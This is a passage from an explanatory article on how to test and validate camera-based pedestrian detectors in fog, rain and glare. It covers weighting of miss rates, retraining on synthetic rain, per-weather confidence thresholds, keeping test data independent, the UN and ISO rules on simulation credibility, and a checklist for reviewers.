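Suppose a speed limit cuts the miss rate in fog from 50% to 5%. The overall miss rate falls by 0.225 points, the same reduction as if a better detector cut the clear-weather rate from 1% to 0.75%. This comparison can help a manufacturer decide what to work on, but it doesn't justify leaving the miss rate in fog at 50%, which is at least 50 times the clear-weather rate.

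The weights also magnify uncertainty in the common conditions. If the 1% in clear weather comes from one miss in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 5.4%. Clear weather would then contribute 4.9 points, nearly three times the whole total in the example. In a sweep with 100 runs in every cell, most of the runs are in rare weather, so large collections of ordinary driving images are a better source for the clear-weather rate.

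Estimating collisions from the miss rate also requires knowing how often pedestrians step out like this. If it happens once every 100,000 km, a miss rate of 1.77% means the detector fails to find a pedestrian in time about once every 5.6 million km. An estimate of deaths would also need the impact speeds, because some of those cars would hit the pedestrian at 15 km/h and others at 40 km/h.

### Early retraining with simulated rain

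Researchers have long retrained detectors on artificial weather. In *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, Volk, Müller and colleagues used a sweep of rain and brightness levels to choose the training images. They added rain to 468 KITTI photographs at 0 to 80 mm/h, with drops on a virtual windscreen, and varied the brightness from 25% to 200%. In the worst combinations, average precision fell from 50.4% to 2.9% for Faster R-CNN and from 48.4% to 0.2% for YOLOv3.

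Difficult situations appeared only in rain above 30 mm/h and in darkened images. The team therefore made a copy of each of the 6,800 training photographs, with simulated rain of 30 to 80 mm/h and 40% to 100% of the original brightness, and retrained both detectors on the originals and the copies. They tested the retrained detectors on 2,062 photographs of real rain, taken from their own drives and YouTube dashcam videos and reserved for testing.

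| Training | Faster R-CNN, real rain | YOLOv3, real rain |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| With random (Gaussian) noise added | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| With simulated rain added | 11.9% | 12.5% |

Training with rain images helped most, but training with Gaussian noise gave 62% of that improvement for Faster R-CNN and 70% for YOLOv3, so much of the benefit didn't require pictures of rain. By contrast, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, left Faster R-CNN almost unchanged at 7.6% and lowered YOLOv3 to 3.4%. RRC, a stronger detector, scored 13.0% on the same real rain without any rain training. The rain-trained detectors lost only about half a percentage point on the original dry photographs.

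All these scores are low, partly because the team required an overlap of 70% instead of the usual 50%. The scores also pool all road users, and only 395 of the 9,551 labelled objects were pedestrians, so the detectors could have improved on cars without improving on pedestrians.

Before relying on their simulated falling rain, Volk and colleagues compared it with real rain. They photographed a scene in rain averaging 52 mm/h and again when it stopped, then added simulated rain to the dry pictures. They counted how many of 20 corner points an image-processing program could match to a reference picture. The average was 16.3 in dry air, 15.7 in the real rain, 15.6 in simulated rain of 40 mm/h and 13.9 at 70 mm/h. By this measure the simulated rain was a little too harsh, though the comparison used only seven frames. The cone detectors that Pettersen and Zhu retrained on artificial weather also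 improved in most conditions, but got slightly worse in snow.

### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

Lowering the confidence threshold in bad weather is quicker than retraining because the network stays the same. In the November 2026 study, the Florida team set a separate threshold for each kind of weather using conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the average share of objects the detector misses.

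The engineer collects n labelled images of, say, fog and chooses the highest threshold at which

(n·R + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the average share of objects missed per image and α is the miss budget. The added 1 stands for a future image in which the detector misses everything. With 128 fog images and a budget of 20%, R can be at most (0.2 × 129 − 1)/128, or 19.4%. The expected share missed in a new foggy image is then no more than 20%, provided that the new image comes from the same mix of conditions as the 128. Thicker fog than in the calibration images voids the guarantee.

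The team tested this with the detector YOLOv8x on DAWN's real photographs. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of the objects in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, on images held back from calibration. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days gave a miss rate of 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the allowed limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

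A braking system could not act on 117 false alarms per frame. A 20% miss budget is also twice the miss rate that the bus shelter requirement allows, and lowering the threshold may not close that gap, because 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001. The budget covers vehicles, two-wheelers and people together, so the detector could meet it while missing far more than 20% of the pedestrians.

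The team then instead fixed the number of false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. If avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms, the software should keep a box whenever its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. With λ fixed, separate weather thresholds gave almost no benefit. Their weighted totals of misses and false alarms were between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold. This is a strong argument against weather-specific thresholds, because much of what they appear to gain in recall comes from accepting more false alarms. The single threshold still discarded some boxes worth keeping in DAWN's fog, where 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cutoff were real.

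### Why a repaired detector needs a new test

A detector retrained on images from the simulator used in the sweep will almost certainly do better in the sweep. The improvement may not carry over to real fog, because the detector may have learned only how this simulator draws fog. CARLA's rain falls at one speed and its streaks have a fixed opacity, so a network could learn to ignore those streaks and still fail in real rain.

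The Florida study contains a likely example. In its review of earlier work, the average precision of DA-Detect, a detector adapted to artificial fog, rose from 23.4 to 42.3 in that fog. The gain apparently did not carry over to real fog. In the study's own test on DAWN's real fog, DA-Detect scored 20.4, compared with 21.4 for what was presumably the same detector without the adaptation.

To find out what a detector has learned, the engineer can test it on images that differ from the training images in successive ways. Suppose retraining raises recall in fog as follows:

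| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulator, same streets and people | 72% | 95% |
| Same simulator, new streets and people | 72% | 90% |
| A second simulator | 70% | 78% |
| Matched track images | 75% | 79% |

The drop from 95% to 90% suggests that the detector memorised some of the scenes. The much smaller gain in the second simulator suggests that it also learned how the first one renders fog. The detector improved by 23 points in the original sweep and by about four points on the track.

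The engineer has to set these images aside before retraining starts. The sweep should be split by street and by figure rather than by frame, because neighbouring frames show the same person at the same shelter. Each street and each figure should appear only in the retraining images or only in the images set aside. The second simulator should use different code for its weather, since a shared fog model would produce the same errors in both.

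If an engineer studies the track failures, adds similar training images and tests on the same track images again, those images no longer provide an independent test. The team should keep a final set unused until it has finished making changes, as Volk and colleagues did with their real-rain data. A new confidence threshold also counts as a change and needs a fresh run of every cell, including those without a pedestrian.

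### What the UN rules ask of a simulator

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which will require simulation tools to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. The UN sent it to governments on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

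Neither text sets a minimum recall for detecting pedestrians in fog. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the framework centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on this argument and on monitoring cars in service than on fixed test methods and pass marks.

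A June proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the bus shelter, they would have to state that the fog equation leaves edges sharp and that CARLA does not give a rainfall rate in mm/h.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of Regulation 185 that are relevant to a sweep. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". Testing must include conditions at and beyond the edge of that domain, and assessors judge simulated, track and road results together. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in reading these paragraphs strictly. Still, the quoted wording favours planned sweeps over a count of miles driven.

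Regulators have not settled how much margin to leave for simulation error. GlobalAutoRegs reports that credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins were all still unresolved at a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones under other UN rules. Guidance on interpreting the new driving rules may come up for adoption in March 2027, according to its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Until then, manufacturers have to justify the margins they choose.

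Driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, falls under Regulation 171, not Regulation 185. Regulation 171 has its own annex on judging the credibility of virtual tools. The European Union has separate rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which also provides for criteria to judge virtual results.

The United States takes part through a different agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to adopt all or part of the global regulation into its own law, and must give the reason in writing if it can't.

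### ISO standards and braking tests

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers identify triggering conditions, judge the risk they create, test known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. A weather sweep mainly tests known hazards. It can show that low sun delays detection, but it would not have revealed an unknown hazard such as the reflective clothing in the ADAC study.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements on the AI component, control over its training and test data, and an argument that ties the evidence together. For instance, a sweep can support a claim that the training data lacked low-sun images. The same argument should show that retraining and test images were kept separate. Neither document sets a minimum recall for pedestrians in fog.

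Other standards cover how engineers describe a test. Xia and colleagues note that ISO 34502 and ISO 34503 treat weather, visibility and road surface conditions as key elements of test scenarios, and that an ISO group is working on methods for testing sensors in bad weather.

The 2024 US standard for automatic emergency braking, NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, tests pedestrian braking in daylight and darkness, but not in rain, in fog or when driving towards a low sun. Before the 2026 revision that added the poles, litter bins and other obstructions described earlier, Euro NCAP's pedestrian protocol also called for a dry track, visibility of more than a kilometre and no direct sun ahead. A pass under the US standard or the older Euro NCAP protocol therefore provides no evidence of how a system performs in fog or glare.

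### A model statement and a reviewer's checklist

A claim that "the detector is safe in fog down to 100 metres" goes well beyond any single sweep. With invented results, a defensible statement might read:

> In simulated daytime fog with 100 metres' visibility, this version of the detector confirmed 96 of 100 pedestrians early enough for a car to stop from 30 mph on a dry road (95% interval 90–98%, treating the runs as independent). At 50 metres it confirmed 61 of 100 (51–70%). It raised no false alarms in 50 runs without a pedestrian at each visibility, so the true false-alarm rate at each could still be as high as about 7%. The runs used 100 different figures at five bus shelters, none of which appeared in training. In 100 matched track scenes, the simulator reproduced 12 of the detector's 18 real misses. The results do not cover night, drops on the windscreen or reflective clothing, and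 do not measure how often such failures occur on the road.

Someone reviewing a sweep can test its claims with these questions:

- Did the engineers give the fog as visibility in metres, and the rain as more than a slider position? Did they record the simulator version?
- Was the sun in the picture in the glare runs, and did the camera's exposure have time to settle?
- Does a success mean a confirmed detection before the stopping distance for that road surface?
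- Did every cell use the same confidence threshold? If the threshold changes with the weather, how does the car recognise the weather?
- How many false alarms occurred in runs without a pedestrian?
- How many different people and places does each cell contain, and how wide is its interval?
- Did the engineers separate pedestrians whom the detector missed from those whom nothing could have seen?
- Which streets, figures and renderers did the developers use for training or tuning?
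- Did anyone repeat simulated passes on a track, as well as simulated failures?
- If there is an overall failure rate, do its weights count encounters with pedestrians, and where do they come from?
- What margin separates the operating limit from the failure boundary, and how accurately can the car measure the condition?
- Has the detector, the camera or the braking software changed since the sweep?
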